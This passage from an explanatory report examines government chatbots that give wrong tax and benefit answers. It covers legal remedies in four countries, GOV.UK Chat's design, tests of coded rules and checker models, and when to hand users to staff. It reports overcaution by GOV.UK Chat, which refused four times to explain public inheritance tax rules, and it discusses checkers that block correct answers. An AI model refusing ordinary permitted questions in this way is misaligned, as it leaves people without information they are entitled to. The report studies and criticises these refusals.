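The conditions come from an earlier case, Jorgensen, in which Chief Justice Lamer asked whether a reasonable person in the accused's position would consider the official responsible for advice about that law. By that standard, a city's chatbot for businesses is a good source on the city's shop rules, but the federal tax agency's chatbot would not be.

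An employee of the vehicle registration authority told the company in Lévis to expect a renewal notice. The notice never arrived because the authority left the apartment number off the address, and police later stopped the company's vehicle with an expired registration. The Court convicted the company because it had not asked about the law, and the employee had described an administrative practice, not the duty to pay the fee on time. Similarly, if a chatbot promised Carla a reminder about her food licence, she would still have to renew the licence even if the reminder never came.

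A court did accept the defence from a fisherman accused of exceeding his licence's limit on snow crab. OHS Insider reports that he had asked an appropriate official whether the government would enforce the limits. The official said no, which matched several years of practice.

*Entrapment by Estoppel* (2010), an article for defence lawyers, traces the American defence of that name to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Raley v. Ohio* (1959). A state commission investigating communism had led witnesses to believe they could refuse to answer incriminating questions, but an immunity statute had removed that right, and Ohio convicted them for refusing. The Court held that three of the convictions violated due process. It split equally on the conviction of a fourth witness, whom the commission had directed to give his address, so that conviction stood.

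Carla would have to show that the government clearly told her she could refuse cash. Under the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Hancock* (2000), vague or contradictory comments are not enough. If she had asked the chatbot twice and got a yes and a no, she would probably lose. Under the same court's *U.S. v. Hawkins* (1992), reliance is reasonable only if a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have believed the advice and had no reason to inquire further. A prosecutor could argue that an instruction to check the linked page was such a reason. As in Canada, the court would also have to treat the chatbot's answer as coming from an official.

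England has no general defence of this kind, but in Postermobile (1997) a court stopped a prosecution as an abuse of process because council officers had told the company that it didn't need consent for its advertisements. German criminal law excuses someone who could not have avoided a mistake about the law, and advice from the responsible authority can help show that the mistake was unavoidable.

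These rules would help a real New York shopkeeper less, because the penalties there are civil. A state law that took effect in 2026 sets fines of up to $1,000 for a first offence and $1,500 for repeat offences (ABC7 New York's *New York State law requiring stores to accept cash payments takes effect*). The shopkeeper could still show officials the saved chat and ask for leniency, but would have to take down the sign either way, unless an exception applied, such as the one for shops with a machine that puts cash on a prepaid card (the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments*).

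### Suing for the loss

Penalty relief does not help Anna, who missed the £300 heating grant, or Ben, who spent £80 on a heater. They need compensation, and the law on compensation varies much more between countries than the law on penalty relief.

In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many careless acts but excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation. In United States v. Neustadt (1961), a couple had overpaid for a defective house after relying on a federal appraisal. They argued that the government had inspected the house carelessly. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because their loss came from relying on what the government told them, and the exclusion covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones.

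Anna's and Ben's claims would probably fail for the same reason, even if they complained about careless testing rather than the false answer. Even a perfect transcript wouldn't help, because the Act excludes this whole type of claim. It also excludes claims about assessing or collecting tax. Cities and states have their own rules. New York's highest court held in McLean (2009) that a city is not liable for discretionary decisions, and is liable for routine acts only if it owed the claimant a special duty.

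Britain has no such general exclusion. Since Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), a person who takes responsibility for a statement can be liable for making it carelessly, and broadly the same rule applies to public authorities. In Welton (1997), a council's environmental health officer told the owners of a guest house to carry out expensive building work that the law didn't require, and the council had to compensate them.

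An Australian case, Shaddock v Parramatta City Council (1981), is closer to one in which a chatbot leaves something out. A buyer's solicitor asked the council in writing whether road-widening plans affected a property, and the council returned a certificate that didn't mention its plans. The High Court held the council liable for the certificate, but not for a similar answer that an unidentified employee had given by phone.

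Anna could cite Shaddock to argue that it is reasonable to rely on a typed official answer. The agency would reply that the council in that case answered a formal application about one property, whereas a chatbot gives instant answers to anyone. It would also point to its warning, since the bank in Hedley Byrne escaped liability by giving its reference "without responsibility". However, later British legislation requires many such disclaimers to be reasonable. Anna's claim is arguable, but a £300 grant would hardly justify the legal costs.

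Canadians can also sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but they must show that they were owed a duty of care and that the error caused their loss. In Leroux (2014), a British Columbia court found that the tax agency owed a taxpayer a duty of care, but awarded him nothing because the agency's negligence had not caused his losses.

German law is the most favourable of the four to people like Anna and Ben. The state must pay damages when an official culpably breaches a duty owed to the claimant, and courts have long held that official information must be correct, clear and complete. Ben could claim his wasted spending, but not the grant. Claimants must first use any available legal remedy against the decision. If the official was merely negligent, the state pays only when the claimant cannot recover the money elsewhere.

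A claimant misled by a chatbot must still show human fault, perhaps in how officials tested or supervised it. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a paper by the German parliament's research service, notes that fault is often hard to prove against private operators of AI. It also describes a Kiel court's ruling that a platform was liable for publishing damaging false information because it had deliberately used software inadequately trained for such cases. The same reasoning would fit a claim against an agency that launched a chatbot without checking it on common questions.

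### Complaints and discretionary payments

For a loss of £80 or £300, a complaint is usually more realistic than a lawsuit. The person doesn't have to prove a duty of care, only that the agency handled the matter badly and that this left them worse off. Useful evidence includes the saved chat, receipts, and anything showing what they would have done if they had been given the right answer. Anna's case would be stronger if she had a half-completed application dated before the deadline.

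In Britain, someone misled by HMRC can complain to it and then to the Adjudicator, who reviews complaints about the tax authority. The final recourse is judicial review in the High Court, which Needham calls "ruinously costly" in *When HMRC gives wrong advice*. A cheaper option is to have an MP refer the complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The Department for Work and Pensions also has a discretionary scheme that can compensate people for benefits lost through its mistakes. A similar scheme for the heating grant could pay Anna £300 without changing the rules on late claims.

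This route is weak because the government can refuse to pay. In March 2024 the Ombudsman recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 for women affected by late notice of a rise in their pension age. That December, the government accepted that it had made mistakes but declined to pay.

Canada has a Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, whose office said in 2025 that about 24% of its complaints involved call centres. The Ombudsperson can investigate and recommend changes but cannot order compensation. Departments can make ex gratia payments, which they don't legally owe. In the United States, the Taxpayer Advocate Service gives free help with IRS problems but cannot award damages. Congress can pass a private act to pay one person, but this is not a practical remedy for a chatbot's mistakes. German tax offices can waive tax when collecting it would be unfair, and people can petition parliament.

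### People with accountants and people with chatbots

Suppose two Americans claim the same wrong deduction and each underpays by $6,000. One gave an accountant all the facts and followed the advice. The other answered the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions and relied on its answer. The accountant's client has an established argument against the $1,200 penalty, while the other taxpayer must argue against it despite the tool's disclaimer.

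Blank and Osofsky argue that the penalty rules favour people who can afford advisers. One penalty defence requires a "reasonable basis" in formal sources such as regulations or court decisions, which a professional can find and most chatbot users can't. People who check nothing beyond the chatbot's answer are the most exposed to a wrong one and the least likely to have that defence.

The advantage of paid advice has limits. The IRS handbook says that relying on an adviser generally doesn't excuse late filing or payment. In Britain, having an adviser can weaken a claim to rely on official guidance. Tax Insider's *HMRC guidance* explains that the High Court ruled against Aozora partly because the company had relied on its adviser and didn't know about HMRC's manual. But paid advice does have an unfair advantage when an American return is inaccurate. HMRC's factsheet shows that this is avoidable,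 because it treats asking the tax authority and asking an adviser alike.

Blank and Osofsky would let people use reasonable reliance on any automated guidance as a defence to penalties. The Treasury could do this by adding answers from automated tools to the sources that taxpayers may cite. Users might enter false facts to get a convenient answer, for instance by ignoring a question about whether equipment is for business use. They reply that reliance would still have to be reasonable, and that taxpayers could be required to disclose it when they file. They also want every tool to offer a dated, downloadable record of the questions and answers.

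These proposals are sensible because the government would still collect the tax and would give up only a penalty on someone who had tried to comply.

Their proposal to bind agencies covers only tools that give everyone the same answer, and the professors justify it for statements that do not conflict with formal law. It could help someone an agency had told how it would use its discretion, but not Ben, because the answer he received contradicted the statute. It also does not fit generative chatbots well, because their answers change with the wording of the question.

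The table shows the usual position of someone who has followed a chatbot's wrong answer.

| Country | Underlying liability | Penalty | Damages | Discretionary payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Remains | Relief possible for reasonable cause, but doubtful under the written-advice rule | Excluded for misrepresentation | Rare, and may need an act of Congress |
| United Kingdom | Usually remains, unless the taxpayer has a legitimate expectation | None for an inaccurate return if the taxpayer took reasonable care, or for a late one with a reasonable excuse | Possible if the authority took responsibility for the answer | Departments can compensate, and an ombudsman can recommend it |
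| Canada | Remains, unless the cabinet forgives the tax | The tax agency can cancel penalties and interest | Possible, but duty and causation are hard to prove | Ex gratia payments are possible |
| Germany | Usually remains | An unavoidable mistake of law can excuse an offence | Available if an official was at fault | Tax offices can waive tax on grounds of fairness |

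## Which checks on sources and answers reduce errors?

Searching for sources before answering and working out the result in ordinary program code have both reduced errors in tests. The largest measured gains came from using code, in tests on American tax. GOV.UK Chat has become more accurate overall, but the Government Digital Service (GDS) has not published how much each stage of the system contributed. The chatbot's check on finished answers doesn't appear to compare them with their sources.

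### A question about a house

When LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, the chatbot wrongly said no. The published accounts don't show which stage failed, but GDS has described the system in enough detail to follow such a question through it. (The descriptions date from 2024 to 2026, so some details may have changed.)

GDS chooses which pages the chatbot can search before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, and the chatbot's index held about 100,000 of them in October 2025, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* gives a figure of 80,000 at launch. Filtering by document type and date can keep out an old announcement of a tax change that never happened, but it can't detect a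 guidance page that looks current but is wrong. If an exception appears only in a type of document that GDS has excluded, the chatbot won't find it.

Edits to a page reach the index almost at once. GDS engineers chose this over a copy that could be days out of date, according to *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024).

Software then splits the pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 sections, about seven per page. The 2023 prototype worked with whole pages, and the Government Digital Service found that it sometimes couldn't answer because a page was too long. Keeping the headings with each section prevents some misreadings. For example, without its heading about husbands and wives, "You do not pay tax on the gift" could be read as applying to anyone. However, a condition further down the page may end up in a different section, which the search may not return.

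The search converts the question and each section into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the sections whose lists are closest to the question's. It can therefore match "give my house to my sister" with guidance on "disposing of an asset", but it may also return the rule on gifts to a husband or wife.

The second ranking, by document type, uses weights that GDS staff set after reviewing all the types on GOV.UK. *Engine customisation*, a guide to GOV.UK's separate site search, explains that a similar adjustment helps there because most people who search for "income tax" want public guidance, not HMRC's internal manuals. But the weights could also lower the ranking of a technical page that contains the exception someone needs.

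The model receives each section labelled with a description of its page and the headings above the text. These labels help it distinguish a rule about spouses from a rule about everyone else, though it can still misapply a rule. If the sections answer only part of the question, the model should answer only that part.

The reply cites the pages it draws on. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) explains that the links can lead to the relevant part of a page because the index keeps track of headings. The Government Digital Service reports that its instructions and fixed output format stop the model from inventing links. But a false sentence can still come with a genuine link. For example, the reply about the sister could have cited a real page on capital gains tax.

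Finally, another call to a language model checks the reply against a set of rules. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric among the things the check should exclude. DSIT says the check also covers tone, language and quality. Neither description mentions comparing the reply's claims with the sections the search found, so a polite, well-written but false answer about capital gains tax would probably pass. GDS uses a marking model to measure groundedness, but apparently to test the system rather than to approve each answer.

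Some government tools have even less checking. The campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that the Home Office has no quality control for the text its asylum policy search tool generates. The tool is for officials, who should at least know the subject.

GDS believes that its work on the model's instructions greatly improved accuracy and completeness, but has not published a separate figure for the effect. Its only reported result for a particular safeguard is that the system blocked all 508 attempts in the pilots to trick it into an inappropriate reply. This is a good result against misuse, but has little bearing on honest questions about tax. GDS could measure the value of each stage by running the same test questions with and without it.

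### How much does searching help?

The evidence on commercial legal research tools is now rather old. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested several of these tools and GPT-4 on over 200 preregistered legal questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of them accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42%. The legal tools, which search a database before answering, hallucinated less than GPT-4. But Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools, so having a good legal library did not guarantee a good answer.

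Newer models still benefit from searching. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without web search by giving them all the details of a taxpayer's finances and asking them to complete a US tax return.

| Model | Returns fully correct without search | Returns fully correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

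This test is strict because one wrong box makes the whole return wrong. With search, GPT-6 filled in 88.6% of the boxes correctly, but a third of the taxpayers would still have filed a return with a mistake.

Finding the right source is difficult, and some models are much better at it than others. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, GPT 5.5 scored 44% on looking up tax rules and sources, while GLM 5.3 scored 81%. An agency that chooses a model for its fluent writing could pick one that is poor at finding the law.

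In an archived Vals AI test on SNAP, the US food assistance programme, language models passed about 60% of the questions on applying for and renewing benefits. Vals AI concluded that the models were not accurate enough to trust at any stage of a claim.

### Answers approved in advance

An agency can avoid invented answers altogether by having staff write and approve a bank of answers and using the model only to pick the one that best fits the question. This is the scripted design with a much better way of matching questions to answers.

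Using a language model to match questions should help a good deal, since it would recognise most of the ordinary words that the search box on the IRS's collections chatbot did not. But there seem to be no published tests of an official chatbot that works this way, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The model can still pick the wrong answer, and the approved answer can still omit an exception, as some of the IRS's and Emma's did. The number of answers can also grow quickly, since five yes-or-no facts produce 32 combinations. Staff can avoid writing 32 replies by putting the condition in the answer: "If your rent includes heating, you can claim only if your tenancy agreement lists heating as a separate charge." That sentence is correct for every tenant whose rent includes heating, provided they meet the other conditions.

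An answer bank also makes mistakes easy to correct. If the reply about gifts of houses is wrong, an editor can rewrite it that afternoon for everyone who gets it afterwards. Because GOV.UK Chat covers so many pages, GDS avoids fixes for particular questions and looks for improvements that work across all of them. That policy makes sense for a general system, but it leaves a known wrong answer in place until a general improvement happens to fix it.

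### The heating grant as code

Another approach is to have programmers write the eligibility rules as code and let that code make the decision. The language model collects the facts from the conversation, the code works out the result, and the model explains it in plain English. This is one use of "rules as code", which the OECD defines as an official version of rules in a form that computers can use, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*.

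The invented heating grant needs only a few lines of Python:

```python
def heating_grant(household_income, heating, separate_charge, claim_date):
    if None in (household_income, heating, claim_date):
        return "Ask for the missing fact"
    if claim_date > date(2027, 3, 31):
        return "No: claims have closed"
    if household_income >= 20000:
        return "No: household income is too high"
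    if heating == "own bill":
        return "Yes"
    if heating == "in rent":
        if separate_charge is None:
            return "Ask if the agreement lists heating separately"
        if separate_charge:
            return "Yes"
    return "No: the household does not bear the heating cost"
```

Suppose a tenant types in January, "We have £18,000 a year and our rent includes heating. Can I get the grant?" The model enters the income, the date and "in rent", but has no information to enter about the separate charge. The code finds that the tenant meets the deadline and income tests, but the charge information is missing, so it returns a question about the tenancy agreement. The tenant gets a yes or no only after answering that question.

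The code prevents some misstatements of each kind, but none of them completely.

| Kind of misstatement | What the code prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False rule | The model can't apply an income limit of £30,000 | The model may add an invented half-rate grant when it explains the result |
| Material omission | The model can't skip the rule on tenancy agreements | The programmer may have read only the agency's main page, which omits that rule |
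| Right rule, wrong facts | The model can't get a result without an income figure | The model may enter the tenant's own salary as the household's income |
| Out-of-date rule | An old deadline on a forgotten web page has no effect | Nobody may remember to change the date in the code |

The agency could reduce the first risk by displaying the code's result in a fixed sentence, separate from the model's explanation. It could reduce the third by showing the tenant the facts it is about to use.

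Code works well for rules with clear conditions, such as an income threshold of £20,000. When a rule depends on judgement, such as whether an expense is "necessary" for someone's business, a programmer can only pass the question back to the user, as the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant does.

Governments have worked for years on turning legal rules into code. New Zealand's Better Rules programme began in 2018, and France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a language designed for legislation. The Australian state of New South Wales translated a gaming regulation into code in 2020 and built a compliance tool on it. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that most such projects are still pilots and concentrate on benefit eligibility, tax calculations and similar rules.

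### Tests of coded tax rules

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested a design much like the one for the heating grant, using 100 invented tax cases and nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the tax due, to the nearest dollar.

In the simplest version, the model read the statutes and calculated the tax itself. In another, the researchers supplied hand-written code for the statutes and five similar cases as examples, so the model only had to translate the facts into code. They also tried accepting an answer only when two attempts agreed.

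| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 alone, two attempts must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $218.64 |
| GPT-5 with coded statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 with coded statutes, must agree with GPT-5 alone | 71 | 5 | 24 | $64.98 |
| GPT-4.1 with coded statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 with coded statutes, must agree with GPT-4.1 alone | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

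Coded statutes cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 9, though the worked examples probably helped too. The researchers' code can solve every case if people enter the facts by hand, so the nine remaining errors almost certainly came from how the model entered the facts, a weakness illustrated by the tenant's salary.

The cost column includes overpaid tax in full, a 20% penalty for large underpayments, and $270 for each case the system declines. GPT-5's five refusals account for $13.50 of its $15.78 cost per case, and its nine errors add only $2.28. GPT-4.1 made only eight errors, but they account for over $234 of its cost per case because some were large. These estimates are imprecise, since one large error can change them a lot.

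In the last row, GPT-4.1 made no errors but declined to answer in more than half of the cases. No errors in 47 answers is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7.5%.

Writing the code by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In the 2024 experiments that Digital Government Hub describes, GPT-4o could help turn benefits policy into code but needed human oversight for complex rules. The same project asked chatbots who was eligible for SNAP or Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 4.5 for relevance but only 2.0 for completeness. Answers about a single condition averaged 3.1 for completeness, which suggests that asking about conditions one at a time helps. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies, and much stronger models have since replaced those tested.

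Han and colleagues built a system in which a model reads tax forms and instructions and writes a small piece of code for each box. The software compares the results with sample returns, and the model rewrites the code for any box whose result doesn't match. They then tested the finished program on separate returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), an existing set of test cases. The program written by GPT-6 got every return for 2025 right, while GPT-6 alone with web search got 66% right. The program written by Claude Opus 5.5 got 85% right, and a more ordinary debugging method raised that to 95%.

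The percentages fit 50 returns for the models working alone and 40 for the coded versions, so the two groups may have been given different tests and the comparison may not be exact. But a difference of ten returns is too small to explain the gap.

A perfect score also leaves some code untested, because the test returns used about 73% of the program's branches, the points where it treats one group of taxpayers differently from another. Legal exceptions are often coded as branches, and an error in one does no harm until a taxpayer covered by that exception files a return.

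To look for such errors, the researchers had an AI coding tool try to prove, for each of 50 boxes, that Claude Opus 5.5's code and a reference version would always give the same result. It proved this for 43 boxes and found inputs that produced different results for the other seven. Six were Claude's mistakes, and the seventh was an error in the reference version, which gave certain widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions allowed $200,000. Agencies could use the same method to check their existing calculators.

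### A second model that checks the first

Many rules are too vague or too minor to write as code. For these, an agency could have a second model check each reply before the user sees it. This model splits the reply into claims, looks for a passage that supports each one, and blocks or sends back anything without support.

This might have caught the answer about the sister. If the search had returned only the rule on gifts to a husband or wife, the checker should have flagged that the passage doesn't cover sisters. But it would pass a reply about the heating grant that gives only the income limit and the deadline, because the sources support both claims.

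To catch omissions, the checker would also have to list the conditions in the retrieved text and look for each one in the reply. It would still miss conditions on pages that the search hadn't found, and it couldn't detect errors in the official pages themselves.

No published study seems to have measured claim-by-claim checking on an official chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from Jurayj and colleagues, who ran GPT-5 twice and required both attempts to agree. This cut the wrong answers from 24 to 9 and lost only three correct ones. The remaining errors survived because both attempts made the same mistake. A checker built on the same model as the chatbot could also make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

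A checker will also block some good answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker blocks 60 of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Users then see 855 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to about 95.5%. But 105 people get no answer, including 45 who would have had a correct one. GDS worried about this when it designed its own check, and *Output guardrails* (2024) warns that blocking too many good answers would make the service worse for users.

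### Delay, upkeep and coverage

GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer in the pilots. According to GDS, users found this acceptable, but their satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster replies. Users also liked seeing the start of a reply while the model wrote the rest. GDS is considering this change, but it would first have to redesign some of its safeguards, because it now checks the whole reply before anyone sees it. A claim-by-claim check would also make it harder to show replies early, and would add its own delay.

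In 2024 GDS considered a separate check for each kind of problem, but chose a single combined check because it was quicker and cheaper, even though its engineers recognised that a long, complicated set of instructions was more likely to fail. The combined check was a reasonable choice for a pilot with a deadline. But for a service that answers tax questions, catching a false answer would be worth a few more seconds, particularly when the user is about to give away a house.

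Every design also needs maintenance. As of March 2025, GDS had to maintain its own software for splitting pages, and that software didn't yet cover every type of document. Tax software needs work every year. The main part of OpenTaxSolver, a free American tax program, grew from 14,114 lines for 2024 to 16,060 for 2025. Han and colleagues note that Direct File, the IRS's own filing tool, took over two years and $16 million to build. Models that write code should reduce this work, but somebody still has to supply reliable test cases and notice when the law changes.

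Code and approved answers also cover far fewer subjects than a system that searches 80,000 pages. But an agency could keep the general chatbot for most questions and use code for those where a large sum depends on a clear threshold.

Tax-Free Childcare would be a good place to start checking answers with code, because parents can lose so much by going over its income limit. Comparing each parent's adjusted net income with £100,000 would take one line. Working out that income would be harder, because the chatbot would have to ask about savings interest, pension payments and anything else that affects it.

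## When should a chatbot ask, refuse or pass the question to a person?

A chatbot should ask the user a question when one missing fact would settle the answer. It should pass the user to a staff member when a mistake would be serious and the staff member is more likely to be right. But staff are not always more accurate than the chatbot and can be hard to reach, so a handover sometimes leaves the user worse off.

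Suppose the tenant with an income of £18,000 asks about the heating grant again. Apart from guessing, the chatbot can respond in four ways:

- **Ask for a missing fact:** "Does your tenancy agreement list heating as a separate charge?"
- **Give a partial answer:** "Your income is under the limit, but I couldn't find the rule for tenants whose rent includes heating."
- **Decline:** "I can't tell you whether you qualify."
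- **Escalate:** the chatbot passes the conversation to an adviser at the agency.

The best choice depends on what information the chatbot lacks. Asking the tenant helps if the chatbot has the rule but doesn't know what the tenancy agreement says. If it hasn't found the rule, no answer from the tenant will help, and it should say which part of the question it can't answer. An adviser is more useful when the answer depends on the tenant's records or an official's judgement.

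### How GOV.UK Chat sorts requests

GOV.UK Chat first checks each question for personal data. According to GDS, it uses simple pattern-matching to look for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, rejects any question that contains one, and tells the user. Someone who pastes in a letter from the tax office may therefore have to delete the phone number and try again.

The router, a language model, then picks from a set of response types that engineers defined in advance. The Government Digital Service wants this step to help people ask clearer questions, block harmful or irrelevant ones, and offer a next step to people who ask for something the chatbot can't provide, such as advice. If the router picks the wrong type, the chatbot may turn away a question that a GOV.UK page answers.

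In the web pilot, GDS noticed that people sometimes phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. GDS later made the chatbot ask for more detail when a question is ambiguous. GDS gives no answer rate from before the change, so the effect on the current rate of 88% is unknown.

Government designers had found a similar problem when they reviewed 200 questions and answers from a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system connected to GOV.UK. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, reports that when the system answered straight away, it could misread what people needed and lead them to dead ends. When one user asked for the State Pension age, the system replied that it had no specific information and linked to a page where the user could check. The designers sketched a better reply, saying that the age is 66 for most people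 and will rise gradually to 67 between May 2026 and March 2028. Someone close to retirement would need a more exact answer, so the chatbot could ask for their date of birth.

Every extra question also gives people another chance to drop out. In the Canadian government's trials of AI Answers, some users didn't seem to scroll down to the clarifying questions, so the team added a signal that there was more to read. Canada.ca also reports that follow-up questions in the same session were 2% more likely to produce errors. A chatbot should therefore ask only about facts that could change the result, such as the tenancy agreement, and not about the age of the boiler.

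Code for America, a non-profit that works on public services, avoided conversation altogether in a chatbot for its clients. If a client replies, a person takes over immediately, according to the organisation's *Human-Centered, Machine-Assisted*. This is safe, but it needs enough staff to handle every reply.

### Four refusals on inheritance tax

GOV.UK Chat refused four times to tell Ruby Flanagan of Which? how to reduce inheritance tax, and its reasons varied. The first replies were "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". In the third, the chatbot replied that its response didn't meet its content guidelines because it might be unclear, be misleading or amount to professional advice.

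That message suggests that the chatbot wrote an answer but the final check, which GDS says also screens for advice, blocked it. The earlier refusals may have come from the router. If so, two parts of the system differed on whether the chatbot should attempt the question.

GDS has good reason to be careful here, because the best way to reduce inheritance tax depends on a person's family, property and health, and a bad plan can cost far more than a missed £300 grant. But some of the rules are general and public, so the chatbot could have explained that gifts to a husband, wife or charity are usually exempt, and that most other gifts escape the tax if the giver lives for another seven years. It could then have said it couldn't recommend a plan, and suggested asking a solicitor or tax adviser.

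The refusals left Flanagan without the public rules or anyone to ask. As of March 2026, GDS couldn't transfer users to an adviser, though it was working on connecting them to staff in the right department within the same chat.

### When is a handover worth the cost?

A simple rule compares the average cost of an automatic answer with the average cost of a handover. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong.
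- q is the chance that the staff member's answer is wrong.
- H is the loss that a wrong answer would cause. (The harm-weighted error rate discussed earlier used the same letter for the average loss per question.)
- c is the cost of the handover, including the staff member's time and the user's wait.

An automatic answer costs pH on average, and a handover costs qH + c. The chatbot should answer when pH is less than qH + c, which is the same as:

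(p − q)H < c

Suppose the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, staff are wrong 5% of the time, and a handover costs £6. A handover then cuts the chance of a mistake by 5 percentage points, so the chatbot should answer if the loss from a mistake, H, is less than £6 ÷ 0.05 = £120. The table applies this threshold to three questions, using invented losses.

| Question | Loss from an error | Average cost if the chatbot answers | Average cost of a handover | Cheaper choice |
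|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the office close? | £10 | £1 | £6.50 | Chatbot |
| Can I get the heating grant? | £300 | £30 | £21 | Person |
| Will I owe tax if I give my sister this flat? | £20,000 | £2,000 | £1,006 | Person |

The error rates have to be specific to the type of question. If the chatbot were wrong on 40% of questions about gifts of property, the threshold for those questions would fall from £120 to about £17. If it were wrong on only 6%, the threshold would rise to £600.

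A clarifying question can be better than either choice in the table. Suppose asking about the tenancy agreement cuts the chatbot's error rate on the heating grant from 10% to 4%. The average loss then falls from £30 to £12, below the £21 cost of a handover, and the tenant needs only a few seconds to reply.

Under the same rule, escalation does harm when staff are less accurate than the chatbot. If staff are wrong 20% of the time and the chatbot 10%, passing on the heating-grant question raises the average cost from £30 to £66. The handover isn't justified however large the loss from a wrong answer, because a larger loss makes the less accurate choice even worse. The Canadian phone agents' 17% score on individual taxes suggests that staff can be less accurate than a chatbot in practice. An agency with similar staff could send them questions about callers' own accounts, which the Canadian agents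 answered much better, and leave more of the general questions to a well-tested chatbot.

### What if nobody answers the phone?

So far, the calculation assumes that everyone who is handed over gets an answer. Suppose a quarter of tenants give up in the queue and lose the £300 grant. Abandoned calls add £75 to the average cost, wrong answers to the other tenants add £11.25, and the handover itself adds £6, for a total of £92.25. Letting the chatbot answer would be much better, at £30, even though staff make half as many mistakes.

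The drawbacks of a handover also grow as more people join the queue. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies call centres for SNAP food assistance, using data from a Missouri lawsuit. A standard staffing formula assumes that people who hang up don't call back, but many of them redial and make the queue longer. By that formula, one call centre needed eight staff to keep abandoned calls below 10%, while a model that included redialling gave an estimate of 52. At another centre, the two estimates were almost the same, at 56 and 58.

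An agency can reduce phone waits by shortening calls as well as by hiring. Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to bring waits below two minutes. According to *Due Process on Hold*, 50 more would be enough if calls took half as long. A chatbot could shorten calls by collecting the facts before handing the person over to an adviser.

Passing even a modest share of questions to staff can create a lot of work. Civil Service World reports that some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the government thinks its chatbot could handle up to half. If a chatbot took 50,000 of those calls and passed on 12%, staff would get 6,000 back every day.

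### The Social Security phone bot

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration put an AI bot on its national phone line. By July the bot handled nearly 41% of calls, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) reports that the bot could answer 74 frequently asked questions.

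Some press accounts call the bot generative, but an agency spokesperson told Government Executive (*Senate Democrats want more information on SSA's use of AI*) that it only matches a caller's words to those questions and doesn't write the replies. It is therefore a scripted chatbot that uses AI for matching, and it can give a prepared answer to a question the caller didn't ask.

John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the agency might later reclaim. The bot kept giving him general answers, and pressing keys on his phone did nothing. He told KFF Health News that he reached an agent only after the bot "glitched or whatever".

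AARP, which represents older Americans, made about 25 test calls. In one, the caller asked how to estimate a Social Security benefit, and the bot recommended the agency's website. When the caller repeated the question word for word, the bot explained how to apply or get an estimate online, and added that people who couldn't apply online, or who wanted survivors' benefits, should say "agent".

Callers with complicated problems could try saying "agent" to get past the bot, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. But the bot's first reply in this exchange didn't mention that option, and its second offered it only for certain applications. When a caller repeats a question in the same words, the first answer has almost certainly failed, and the bot should offer to transfer the caller to a person without being asked.

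Some callers couldn't try again. Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP the bot cut off some of her clients because it treated their questions as answered. Many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them work out what to ask. She also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

The agency had reasons to automate. It had about 4,700 employees available for the national line in October 2024 and just over 4,000 by the following June. In September 2025, callers who stayed on hold still waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. About 25 million calls over the fiscal year ended without service. If the bot handled simple questions, callers with other questions could reach an employee sooner.

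But the number of calls the bot handles doesn't show how many people it helped. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that only callers who spoke to an employee could take the post-call survey, and 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. McGing could have taken the survey because he eventually reached an employee, but a caller the bot cut off could not. The agency does review transcripts, which could show how often callers repeat themselves or ask for an agent.

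Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said her team had worked on a similar bot but wanted to clean up the policy information behind it first. She is criticising her successors, so her view isn't neutral. But a working transfer to an agent didn't require that cleanup, and it would have spared McGing most of his trouble.

### When staff see the answer first

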